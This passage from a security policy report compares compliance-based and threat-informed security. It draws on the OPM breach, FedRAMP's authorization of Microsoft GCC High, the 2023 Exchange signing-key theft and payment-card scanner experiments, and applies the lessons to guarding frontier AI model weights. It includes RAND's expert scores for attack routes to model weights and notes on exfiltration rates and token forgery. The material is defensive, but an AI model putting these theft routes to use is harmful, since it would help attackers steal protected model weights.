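The personnel records, which covered about 4.2 million current and former employees, were in a data center that the Interior Department ran for several agencies, not on OPM's premises. At the hearing, one congressman cited published reports that blamed China's army, but Archuleta wouldn't comment on who was responsible.

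### OPM's record on the rules

OPM's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, had criticized its security every year since 2007. Michael Esser, who ran the audits, gave the results for fiscal 2014 in his testimony to a House science committee, *Is the OPM Data Breach the Tip of the Iceberg?* (Esser, 2015). That fiscal year ended a month after X2 finished taking the background files.

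| What OPM was supposed to do | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Reauthorize 21 systems that were due | 11 missed the deadline |
| Require smart-card login for its 47 major applications | None required it |
| Keep an accurate list of servers and databases | It had no such list |
| Scan every server for known flaws | Some scans didn't work properly, and some servers had none |
| Send security records from its major systems to a central monitoring tool | 80% of the systems did so |
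| Fix known weaknesses on schedule | 38 of 47 major systems had fixes more than 120 days late |

Eleven of OPM's 47 systems lacked valid authorizations. Two of them were general support systems, the shared networks and servers on which other applications run. More than 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself depended on those two, so many applications with valid authorizations were inheriting controls that nobody had recently assessed. Two other unauthorized systems belonged to the office that handled background investigations. The inspector general's office co-owned another, which tracked whether OPM acted on audit findings.

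By the end of fiscal 2014, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a smart card to join the network, but the applications on the network still accepted a password alone, three years after the White House budget office's deadline. Archuleta testified that OPM did not require a second form of identification from remote users until January 2015, by which time X2 had taken both the background files and the personnel records. GCN says that OPM used multi-factor login for only a small fraction of its staff, which is hard to reconcile with the workstation figure unless the two measure different things.

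Archuleta herself may have contributed to the belief that OPM was compliant. She told the committee in June 2015 that all of OPM's systems were "now authorized". Two months earlier, Seymour had signed a memo extending every authorization that had expired or would expire before October 2016. Under the budget office's guidance, an extended authorization wasn't valid, so the memo didn't make the systems compliant. *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain* (Dissent, 2015) reports that the inspector general's next audit found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization.

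It is less clear which of the systems that lost data had valid authorizations. GCN reports that House investigators found key systems running without them, and Esser identified the two in the background-investigation office, but neither account links the stolen records to the systems without authorizations. In his opening remarks in June, Esser said his office believed OPM's failures had led to the breaches, but under questioning he said he didn't know enough about the break-in to say whether any particular weakness was responsible. The breach therefore can't show how much safer the authorized systems were than the others.

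### Eighteen weaknesses that OPM already knew about

Clearance applicants fill in their questionnaire on a website called e-QIP. In September 2012, an independent assessor reviewing e-QIP for its authorization found 18 vulnerabilities that could have led to a data breach. OPM planned to fix them by September 2013. In July 2015 all 18 were still open, and OPM had just taken the site offline because of flaws in its design. OPM called the shutdown proactive, but Esser pointed out that the agency had known about such problems for years.

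The assessment worked as intended here, because an independent assessor found serious problems in the system and set a schedule for fixing them. An authorization granted after that assessment would normally have lasted three years, so e-QIP may have been officially authorized for the whole period. Esser didn't say that X2 exploited any of the 18 flaws, so they are evidence of how OPM treated known risks but not of how the intruder got in.

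The fiscal 2014 figures suggest that e-QIP was typical. Of the 47 major systems, 36 had valid authorizations and 38 had badly overdue fixes. Even if all 11 unauthorized systems were among those 38, at least

38 − 11 = 27

authorized systems also had known weaknesses that were more than 120 days past their deadline. That is three-quarters of the authorized systems. Some of the weaknesses were probably minor, and an ATO doesn't require every fix in advance, but the official who signs it assumes that the fixes will arrive roughly when promised.

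FedScoop's *Accepting information risk* cites a think tank's account of whistleblowers who said that OPM staff had improved security on some systems just to pass inspection. The think tank hadn't confirmed these reports, so they add little to the audits' findings.

Both OPM and its auditor played down the ATO itself, but the auditor defended the assessment behind it. Seymour, explaining why OPM hadn't shut down the unauthorized systems, told the committee that an ATO was "merely the documentation" of a system's controls, which could exist without it. Three weeks later Esser agreed that an ATO was "simply a piece of paper" and didn't make a system secure. But he argued that an agency that skips the assessment doesn't know what weaknesses it has, and that the process almost always finds significant ones.

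Esser had the better argument. Seymour was right that a missing ATO doesn't remove a firewall, but OPM had no accurate list of its own servers, so it had little basis for saying that the right controls were in place anyway. The e-QIP case also partly supports Esser, because without the 2012 assessment OPM might not have known about the 18 flaws.

### The authorization sprint

In fiscal 2016, under new leadership, OPM began an "authorization sprint" to catch up. The sprint was originally planned to last 30 days, and it eventually worked through all 28 systems with expired authorizations. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) then reviewed the results, concentrating on OPM's main internal network because many other systems inherit controls from it.

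Independent assessors had seven days to test that network. They worked from a security plan that was about a year out of date and didn't properly describe the system or its boundary. For some controls, they had no time to collect evidence and relied on staff interviews instead. The tests left out several data centers and OPM's own network monitoring tools. Even so, the assessors found that 202 of the 334 controls they tested were missing or only partly in place.

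An official authorized the network anyway in September 2016, but for one year instead of the usual three because of known problems with the package. At first, OPM couldn't produce a plan for fixing the weaknesses. When it did, the plan covered 15 of the assessors' 66 findings, although OPM's own guide required the plan to list every remaining risk.

OPM accepted all four of the audit's recommendations but disputed some of the criticism. It had been merging two other systems into the network during the assessment, which made the boundary hard to describe. It also said that other assessments covered much of the software left out of the tests, and the auditors partly agreed. Dave DeVries, then OPM's chief information officer, complained that the auditors hadn't seen all the documents, according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017). The auditors had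 by then accepted several late batches, and 51 of the 336 documents they expected for the 28 systems were still missing or out of date.

The merger is a reasonable explanation for a messy security plan, and operators of AI clusters would recognize the problem. But it doesn't explain why 51 findings were missing from the plan for fixing them. The officials who signed these authorizations formally accepted risks that nobody had properly described, and the auditors concluded that those officials couldn't have made a reasonably informed decision.

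The number of valid authorizations rose well before their quality improved. By fiscal 2018 almost every major system had one, but the auditors still doubted the work behind them. An audit for fiscal 2020 found that OPM had dealt with the problem, about four years after the sprint. Anyone judging the agency by its count of valid authorizations would have thought it was in good shape at least a year too early.

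### Too little compliance, the wrong measure, or no penalty

One reading of the breach is that OPM didn't comply enough with security requirements. The House investigators called the breach preventable and, according to SecurityWeek, believed that basic required controls such as two-factor login might have stopped it. This is plausible because X2 got in with a contractor's credentials, and a stolen password is much less useful when logging in also requires a card. The investigators were Republicans examining a Democratic administration, so they had a motive to present the breach as easy to avoid, but the audits support their point that two-factor login was missing.

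Committee members were angry that OPM hadn't encrypted Social Security numbers, but Andy Ozment, a cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that encryption wouldn't have protected the data in this case. X2 had a legitimate user's credentials, and the system decrypts data for its users. More compliance would probably have made the break-in harder, but some of the effort would have gone into controls that wouldn't have hindered this attacker.

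Another reading is that OPM and its overseers were measuring the wrong thing. The authorization deadlines measured whether an assessment had been done, and e-QIP could meet them with 18 open vulnerabilities. The sprint is stronger evidence, because it shows what OPM produced under pressure to get its systems authorized. But the auditors also tracked late fixes, missing logins and unscanned servers, which all mattered to an intruder, and OPM ignored those findings too. A better measure wouldn't have helped much if nobody had to act on it. The audits also didn't test whether someone with a contractor's stolen password could reach the background files, which a simulated attack might have shown.

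The lack of any penalty explains more of why OPM ran systems without authorization. In June 2015 Esser told the committee that there were "essentially no consequences" for doing so. Seymour disagreed, but when a congressman pressed her for an example, she named the quarterly reports that OPM sent to the White House budget office. Esser (2015) added in written testimony, *OPM*, that the offices that owned the systems also had to pay for the authorizations, so an office saved money by skipping one.

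In November 2014 the inspector general recommended that Archuleta consider shutting down the unauthorized systems, and she declined. She said that OPM had to keep paying retirees, and that the intruders were already in the network when the recommendation came. It did come too late for the background files, which X2 had finished copying by August, but the personnel records and fingerprints had not yet been copied. Whether a shutdown would have protected them depends on which systems held them or gave access to them.

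Shutting down a retirement system would hurt so many people that managers have little reason to expect it. Esser also proposed the milder penalty of making security compliance a critical part of system owners' performance reviews. That seems more useful because OPM could apply it every year. Archuleta resigned in July 2015, but only after the breach became public.

Penalties alone might not have been enough, because OPM was also short of money for security. According to the House Oversight Committee's report, OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal 2015, the least of the 24 agencies listed. At another hearing, the committee's chairman said roughly 80% of OPM's technology spending since 2008 had gone to old systems. A manager who faces a penalty but has no budget may well produce the same kind of paperwork that came out of the sprint.

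The lack of consequences is probably the most important of the three explanations, because it accounts for both the skipped assessments and the unfixed flaws. But a penalty for missing ATOs would mainly have produced more ATOs, while a penalty for leaving known weaknesses open past their deadline would have applied to e-QIP from September 2013, ten months before X2 began copying the background files.

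### What applies to an AI developer

Some of OPM's problems have no close equivalent at a frontier AI company. Parts of its systems were 25 to 30 years old and written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. For years, the people responsible for a system's security often had no security training and did the work on top of another full-time job, such as processing retirement applications. A leading developer has newer equipment, dedicated security staff and far more than $7 million a year to spend on security.

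The age of OPM's systems explains less of the breach than the agency suggested. Esser testified that some of the breached systems ran on modern operating systems and databases, which could have supported modern security tools. A developer with a new cluster could repeat many of OPM's mistakes.

X2's use of a contractor's stolen login is probably the most relevant detail for AI developers, who also depend on contractors. They also place copies of their weights in other companies' data centers, much as OPM kept personnel records at the Interior Department. An attacker may find it easier to steal a contractor's credentials than to defeat the developer's own defenses. The two unauthorized support systems resemble a cluster's management plane, since a weakness in either exposes everything that depends on it. A developer that can't assess all its systems at once should start with the management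 plane.

OPM's failed clean-up shows that removing one intruder can leave another in place. OPM removed X1 and believed its data was safe, but X2 stayed for almost 11 more months. In 343 days, the length of X2's intrusion, a thief held to the 10-megabit-per-second limit discussed earlier could copy a one-terabyte model 37 times. The limit helps only if someone notices the traffic, and OPM's logs were too poor to establish even afterward what data had left the network.

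The breach is much weaker evidence about whether a fully compliant developer could stop a capable state. OPM never came close to full compliance, and X2 didn't have to defeat the smart-card logins that the rules required. Breaches of systems that passed their assessments are better evidence.

OPM suspended authorizations in 2015 because it was about to move everything to new data centers, where every system would need a new authorization anyway. Its $93 million estimate for the project left out the most expensive part, moving its roughly 350 systems. OPM later abandoned the plan, and many of the systems stayed where they were without a valid authorization. Its reason for the suspension may be the most tempting one for an AI developer to copy, because a frontier developer nearly always has a new cluster under construction and could use the same excuse every year to put off fixing the one that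 holds its weights now.

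## Systems that passed assessment and remained insecure

OPM skipped some assessments and ignored the results of others, but systems that officials examined and approved can also be insecure. The assessor may be unable to check a company's claims, the standard may omit an important weakness, or the system may change after the assessment. Giving assessors more access would help only with the first problem. An incomplete standard has to be rewritten, and a changing system has to be checked more often.

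### Five years without a diagram

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's email and office software for agencies and defense contractors that handle highly sensitive data. FedRAMP authorized it on December 26, 2024, although FedRAMP's reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reconstructed the review in March 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

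The Justice Department approved GCC High first. Microsoft hired an outside firm to assess the product, the department did its own evaluation, and in early 2020 the department authorized the service and began using it. FedRAMP's office received the authorization package that April. FedRAMP requires encryption for data in transit, so its reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers in each part of GCC High and how Microsoft protects it along the way. Microsoft said producing them was too difficult. The reviewers then asked for a diagram of the email service alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data is encrypted and decrypted.

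That detail matters because data is exposed wherever a server decrypts it. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts every connection, even if a message passes through a dozen servers that each decrypt it. Without a diagram, an assessor can't count those servers or check who controls them. An assessor would need a similar diagram to find where a frontier developer decrypts its weights between the training cluster and 30 serving sites.

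Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had shared the information in the diagrams in other ways. John Bergin, who handled the talks for the company, said that FedRAMP had no standard for such drawings, so reviewers could always find something missing. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products.

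In October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. Over three and a half years, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on the package and held 18 technical sessions. Those hours equal 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, so most of the delay was probably waiting.

The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. It had been using GCC High for more than three years, and replacing it would have been expensive. In the summer of 2024, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It still favored authorization, largely because refusal would have affected agencies that already depended on the product. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning of unknown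 risks.

Microsoft says it has met the conditions and that FedRAMP never told it about the reviewers' lack of confidence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said that the program has since strengthened its oversight and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. The authorization is hard to defend even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was missing information.

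By 2024, FedRAMP was in a weak position to reject Microsoft's GCC High because agencies may use a service while it is under review. GCC High had already spread through the government, and Microsoft had sold it to defense contractors such as Boeing as meeting FedRAMP's requirements. Reviewers of AI services could face the same problem. If thousands of officials start using a model within 30 days of its release, as the Pentagon intends, a reviewer who finds a flaw in the third month will have to ask them to stop using it.

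ProPublica doesn't connect any breach to the undocumented parts of GCC High. The case is good evidence that officials approved a system they couldn't verify, but much weaker evidence that the system was easy to break into.

The review missed at least one important fact. Burke (2025), in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, reported that Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers gave instructions to American "digital escorts", who often lacked the skill to recognize malicious code. Microsoft said it had disclosed the program to the government, but the Pentagon's technology agency hadn't heard of it.

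Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High, and Justice Department officials learned of it from the press. The company acknowledged the security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, though it said it had told officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China for government systems. The Pentagon now bars personnel from adversarial countries from its cloud systems and requires escorts to understand the technology they supervise, according to *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation* (Dudley, 2025).

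### Assessors who depend on the company they assess

Cloud companies choose and pay the firms that assess them for FedRAMP. An assessor who writes a harsh report may lose the client to a more lenient one.

Coalfire and then Kratos assessed GCC High for Microsoft. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could barely get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such warnings in confidence because it knew they might not want to put them in an official report. Kratos's official assessment recommended GCC High. The firm "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every required diagram. Coalfire declined to respond. GSA sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and says they should put problems in the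 formal report.

If the former reviewer is right, an agency that read only the official assessment knew less than FedRAMP did. The account of the private warnings comes from one anonymous person, but FedRAMP encouraged such warnings, which suggests that it didn't expect paid assessors to be fully candid in writing.

Changing who pays would solve only part of the problem. The government paid FedRAMP's reviewers, and they couldn't get the diagrams either. They were freer to say so, and did, but the program authorized the product anyway. Assessors also need the power to make a company answer, and officials willing to refuse approval when it doesn't.

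The government has since become more dependent on the paid firms. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget, its lowest in a decade. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) treats the assessors' conflict of interest as a warning for agencies now buying AI services. Those services are already going through FedRAMP's redesigned process, which issued its first full certification at roughly the old moderate level to the AI company Perplexity (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*).

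### A signing key from 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud and read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and many other people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organizations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

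When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and open mailboxes without a password or smart card. The hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016.

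Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced keys of this type by hand and stopped doing so that year after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, and the key still worked. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had created a shared list of valid keys for its consumer and business systems without properly updating the software that told them apart. A token signed with the consumer key could therefore open a government mailbox.

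The hackers got into accounts at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft missed the intrusion, but the State Department noticed it on June 15, and an alert the department had written itself helped confirm it. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen, but it lacked the logs to determine what had happened. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realized that it had no direct evidence for this explanation, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

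### What authorization covered, and what would have helped

ProPublica reports that the government service the hackers entered was GCC, a cheaper counterpart to GCC High, and that FedRAMP had authorized it. The personal accounts were consumer accounts, which FedRAMP doesn't assess for federal use. Some of the affected organizations were British.

The stolen key belonged to the consumer identity system, which may have been outside GCC's authorization boundary. The board's review doesn't settle this. If it was outside, the hackers could have reached the mailboxes even if every control inside the boundary worked as documented, except the check on which keys to accept. A developer that encrypts its weights at 30 sites faces a similar risk if the assessment leaves out the server that releases the decryption keys.

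The Cyber Safety Review Board listed measures that would have prevented, limited or helped detect the intrusion. The main ones are below, with their likely effects.

| Measure | Likely effect on this intrusion |
|---|---|
| Replacing keys automatically, for example every month | The 2016 key would have stopped working years earlier |
| Alerts for old keys | Microsoft would have known that the key was still active |
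| Checking each token against a record of tokens actually issued | Mail servers would have rejected the forgeries |
| Separate keys for each customer | One stolen key would have opened one customer's mailboxes |
| Correctly separating consumer keys from business keys | Government mailboxes would have stayed closed, but consumer accounts would still have been exposed |
| Storing keys in isolated systems | The key would have been harder to steal |
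| Detailed access logs for every customer | More victims could have noticed the intrusion themselves |

Microsoft's competitors already used several of these measures. Google redesigned its identity system after a 2009 breach that investigators have linked to Storm-0558. Where possible, it now records tokens when it issues them and replaces keys automatically.

The board found that government standards "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". SP 800-53 has a general control for managing cryptographic keys, SC-12, but it largely leaves the rules to each organization. An assessor could have confirmed that Microsoft had such rules without checking whether one key could open nearly every mailbox. The board recommended adding its technical measures to the SP 800-53 catalog and strengthening FedRAMP's logging requirements.

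But a better catalog might not have been enough, because Microsoft's practices also changed. An assessor who visited in 2020 would have found that Microsoft still replaced its consumer keys, though rarely. That year Microsoft also bought a networking company, Affirmed Networks, and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to the corporate network from a laptop that Storm-0558 had already compromised. The group was inside the network from April to August 2021. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key, though it has no specific evidence.

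One change was a decision to stop a routine task and the other was an acquisition in a different line of business, and neither looks like the kind of new feature that would prompt a company to ask for a review. The board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorizations, starting with widely used services, and hold special reviews in particularly serious cases. A frontier developer that pauses a security procedure after it interrupts training would create the same problem, because its last assessment would still describe the procedure as working.

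### Six scanners and a deliberately insecure shop

Both Microsoft cases came to light because something went wrong. Researchers can instead test an assessment by building an insecure system and having it assessed, as Rahaman, Wang and Yao did in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019).

Businesses that take payment cards must meet a security standard set by a council of the major card companies. Most online shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and passing a quarterly scan, in which an outside company's software probes the shop's website for flaws. Generally, only the largest shops have to be audited.

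Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. Under the rules, a shop had to fix 26 of those 29 to be certified. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them approved by the council, then fixed only what each company demanded and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
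|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4, which share the same technology | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified an online shop that still had serious flaws. None noticed that it sent sensitive information over unencrypted connections, or that attackers could send commands to its database through the login pages. They missed these flaws partly for technical reasons, since such database flaws are hard to find from outside, and four general-purpose website scanners did little better. But the companies also passed flaws they had found. All six saw that the database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix.

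The standard covered these flaws, so the fault lay in verification. The questionnaire can't make up for poor verification because it relies on the merchant's honesty. The researchers judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest merchant version, or about 9%.

Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real websites that take card payments, using 17 tests gentle enough not to disrupt them. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This figure is less reliable than the result of the shop experiment, because the researchers assumed that the sites were certified and couldn't confirm it. Some sites may also have changed since their last quarterly scan. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere hadn't been altered. An attacker can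 exploit this flaw only by first tampering with a script. More immediately dangerous flaws were rarer. About 14% of the sites failed to force encrypted connections, and 5% exposed a database port to the internet.

The scanning companies have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP's assessors, since a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one. The experiment can't show that this caused the lenient results, and six companies are too few to tell whether approval or price matters. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing its tests so that scanners can't learn to pass them, and that it warns or removes scanners after complaints. These measures give it some control over quality, but the four approved scanners had presumably passed its tests.

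### Following a standard to the letter

An honest assessor with full access can still approve an insecure system if the standard is poor. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) looked for security problems that would remain in an organization that complied perfectly.

Stevens and colleagues had six researchers go through three US standards line by line, reading each requirement literally, as someone working through a checklist might. The standards cover payment cards, the electric grid, and federal tax information, and the last is based largely on SP 800-53. Read this way, a rule to review security logs once a week would allow an intruder several days to copy data and leave, even if the organization never missed a review.

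They identified 148 problems of varying severity. Experts at organizations that use the standards then assessed 49 of them, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems, and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. So the experts supported

(36 + 10) ÷ 49 ≈ 94%

of the problems they assessed. That is strong support for the researchers' judgment on those 49, but the other 99 had no such check, and the 94% may not apply to them.

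The study measures what a standard permits, and many organizations do more than their standard requires. It also doesn't show how often attackers exploit these problems. Still, compliance experts told the researchers that organizations commonly treat the standards as checklists, so the literal reading is fairly realistic. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard. A company that discovers a software flaw can usually tell the vendor, but someone who finds that a password rule is unsafe may not know whom to tell. Until the rule is changed, every organization that follows it will have the same weakness.

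### The missing base rate

None of this shows whether authorized systems are safer than unauthorized ones. That would require comparing breach rates in the two groups, and almost all the cases above involve approved systems.

Suppose there are 500 authorized cloud services and 500 similar services without authorization. If hackers break into 10 of the authorized services and 50 of the others in a year, the rates are

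10 ÷ 500 = 2% and 50 ÷ 500 = 10%.

Suppose there are equal numbers of authorized and unauthorized services, and hackers break into ten of the authorized ones and fifty of the unauthorized ones. Authorized services would have one-fifth the breach rate, yet journalists and review boards would still have ten embarrassing cases to investigate. If hackers broke into only five of the unauthorized services, authorized ones would have twice the breach rate, but journalists and review boards would have the same ten cases to investigate.

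Nobody has published such a comparison for federal cloud services. Mitch and colleagues studied compliance regimes for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, payment cards and other sensitive areas. They couldn't firmly conclude which gives the best security, because too little information is public about how well the organizations under each regime are protected.

Even a full count of known breaches would be hard to interpret. Attacks that a control stops early often leave no public record, so the benefits of compliance are harder to see than its failures. Some successful attacks also stay hidden. British victims of the 2023 email theft lacked the detailed logs that the State Department had paid for, and the hackers might have kept reading mail for much longer if the department had not raised the alarm. Authorization could look less effective than it is because services that hold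 government secrets probably attract more skilled attackers, or more effective because companies that can afford it may have had better security to begin with.

The evidence therefore shows that an authorized system can be insecure, but not that authorization is worthless. Experiments like the insecure shop could reduce the uncertainty without years of breach data. A government could plant known weaknesses in a test cluster, such as an unmonitored route to the checkpoints or an old key that still unlocks the weights, and count how many its approved assessors find. That would measure how well assessors find the planted weaknesses, but not whether a foreign intelligence agency would use the same ones.

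## Compliance-based and threat-informed security compared

In compliance-based security, a team starts with a list of required controls and checks that each one is in place. In threat-informed security, the team starts with a specific attacker, such as a foreign intelligence agency, and works out what it wants, what it can spend and how it could get in. The team needs this information to find out which weaknesses the attacker would use. The two methods often recommend the same controls. They differ mainly in which controls a developer would pay for first and what evidence it would accept that they work.

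### Two procedures

The benefits agency's authorization followed the compliance method, which starts from a catalog of controls. The work pauses when every control has supporting evidence, a plan to fix it, or an official's acceptance of the risk.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Inform Your Defense* (2026) describes the other method as a continuous loop of intelligence about attackers, defensive measures and testing. The center belongs to MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. For a developer guarding its model weights, one turn of the loop might go like this:

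1. Name an attacker and a goal, such as a state agency that wants a complete copy of the weights.
2. Set the attacker's resources, such as the 100 people, one year and $10 million of RAND's SL4 attack.
3. Map the routes from outside the company to the weights, including routes through people and suppliers.
4. On each route, find the steps that are cheapest to block or easiest to notice, and pay for those defenses.
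5. Have a skilled team attack the system by the same routes, fix what it finds, and start again.

The main evidence is the result of the simulated attack. If the attacking team gets the weights and the defenders don't catch it in time, the developer has more work to do.

### Three kinds of requirement

A regulator writing either method into rules must decide how much to specify. Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds of requirement. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure, such as a limit of 10 megabits a second on traffic leaving the weight store. An outcome-based rule specifies the result but not the means, for example that nobody can copy the weights out in less than a week without the security team noticing. A risk-informed rule scales with the danger, so it requires more of a developer whose model a foreign state would want than of one whose model is ordinary.

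Prescriptive rules are the easiest to check, because an inspector can read the limit off the gateway's settings. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for contractors with classified information were easier to follow because they left little room for interpretation. But detailed rules can fit a site badly. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose much of an open campus, when better locks on that building would do more good. The US program for chemical plants instead set 18 outcomes and let each site propose its own measures. Inspectors then had to judge whether each proposal was good enough, which takes longer and is more subjective.

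Many regimes mix the three. The chemical program used a risk-informed rule to select sites, covering only those with certain quantities of high-risk chemicals, and then applied outcome-based rules to them. The payment card standard prescribes detailed controls but accepts an alternative if the business can show that it meets the same objective. A similar clause would help an operator whose accelerator fabric can't encrypt traffic.

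Threat-informed security can include prescriptive rules. "Replace signing keys every month" is prescriptive, but it is based on how hackers read government email in 2023. Outcome-based rules can turn into paperwork, with little attention to attackers, if developers only have to describe how they would stop a thief. Outcome-based rules still seem the better default for AI clusters, because the equipment changes every year and the few frontier developers have the staff to write a serious plan. Many small health care providers lacked such staff when US health privacy rules required them to assess their risks.

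### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

According to RAND, even senior security experts are unfamiliar with some of the tools that states use, so a shared list of attack routes is useful. RAND lists 38, which it calls attack vectors. They cover software flaws, stolen logins, weaknesses in the access system and ways around it, AI-specific attacks, isolated networks, physical entry, suppliers, and people. RAND included a route if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. It also included a few because several experts said that real cases existed but weren't public.

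RAND then asked its experts how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed by each route. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Route | Amateur | Professional | Crime group or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
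| Attacking software that lacks an available patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising a supplier's services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
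| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

RAND's assessment covers 38 attack routes. Amateurs have at least a 60% chance of success on none of them, professionals on two, crime groups and insiders on 13, standard state operations on 18, and top-priority state operations on 29. The 18 routes that suit a standard state operation include all 13 that suit crime groups and insiders. A developer that prepares properly for crime groups and insiders has therefore worked on most of the routes a standard state operation would rely on, although the state is more likely to succeed on many of them.

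RAND assumed an average technology company with SL1 defenses, and it counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even when several steps remained. The scores therefore don't estimate the chance that a frontier developer loses its weights. They are also rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but their views varied widely on spies, suppliers and physical entry. This makes the columns for state operations, which a frontier developer most needs, the least certain part of the table.

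The scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific routes could change very quickly. The cost of an attack is also a poor guide to what states will do. RAND points out that a state that has built its tools and infrastructure can reuse them, so later operations cost much less than the first.

### Scoring controls against known attacks

A list of attack routes isn't enough to decide which controls to buy. FedRAMP and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, tried to work that out for cloud services. CISA's *CDM Program .govCAR Fact Sheet* (2020) describes the method they started from. The method divides an attack into four stages (preparing, getting in, staying in and acting) and lists the actions attackers take in each. Analysts record how often each action occurs in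 real attacks and score how well each defense counters it, so that they can find gaps where a common action has no strong defense against it.

FedRAMP first scored the SP 800-53 controls against a list of attacker actions from the National Security Agency, according to Federal News Network's *A threat-based methodology is FedRAMP's next step toward simplicity with rigor*. In February 2021 it switched to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalog of techniques that real attackers have used. According to FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Controls Scoring*, each control in the resulting data has scores for preventing, detecting and responding to every technique, and an overall protection value. A line separates the lowest-scoring fifth of the controls from the rest. Each technique also has a value for how common it is.

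FedRAMP used the results when it updated its baselines. It also hoped to let some systems start operating with only the most effective controls in place, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP eyes .govCAR for other authorization applications* (2021).

MITRE did similar work on the security features of large commercial platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The *Scoring Rubric* from its Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates each feature by how much of an attack technique it covers, how fast it acts and how accurate it is.

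| Score | Preventing the technique | Detecting it | Responding to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Covers little of it | Covers little of it, or coverage is uncertain | Gives analysts information about the attack |
| Partial | Covers a fair amount or more, within hours or days | Covers a fair amount or more, but slowly or with doubtful accuracy | Contains the damage, for example by disabling an account |
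| Significant | Covers most of it, within seconds or a few minutes | Covers most of it within seconds or a few minutes, with few false alarms or misses | Removes the threat, for example by deleting the malware |

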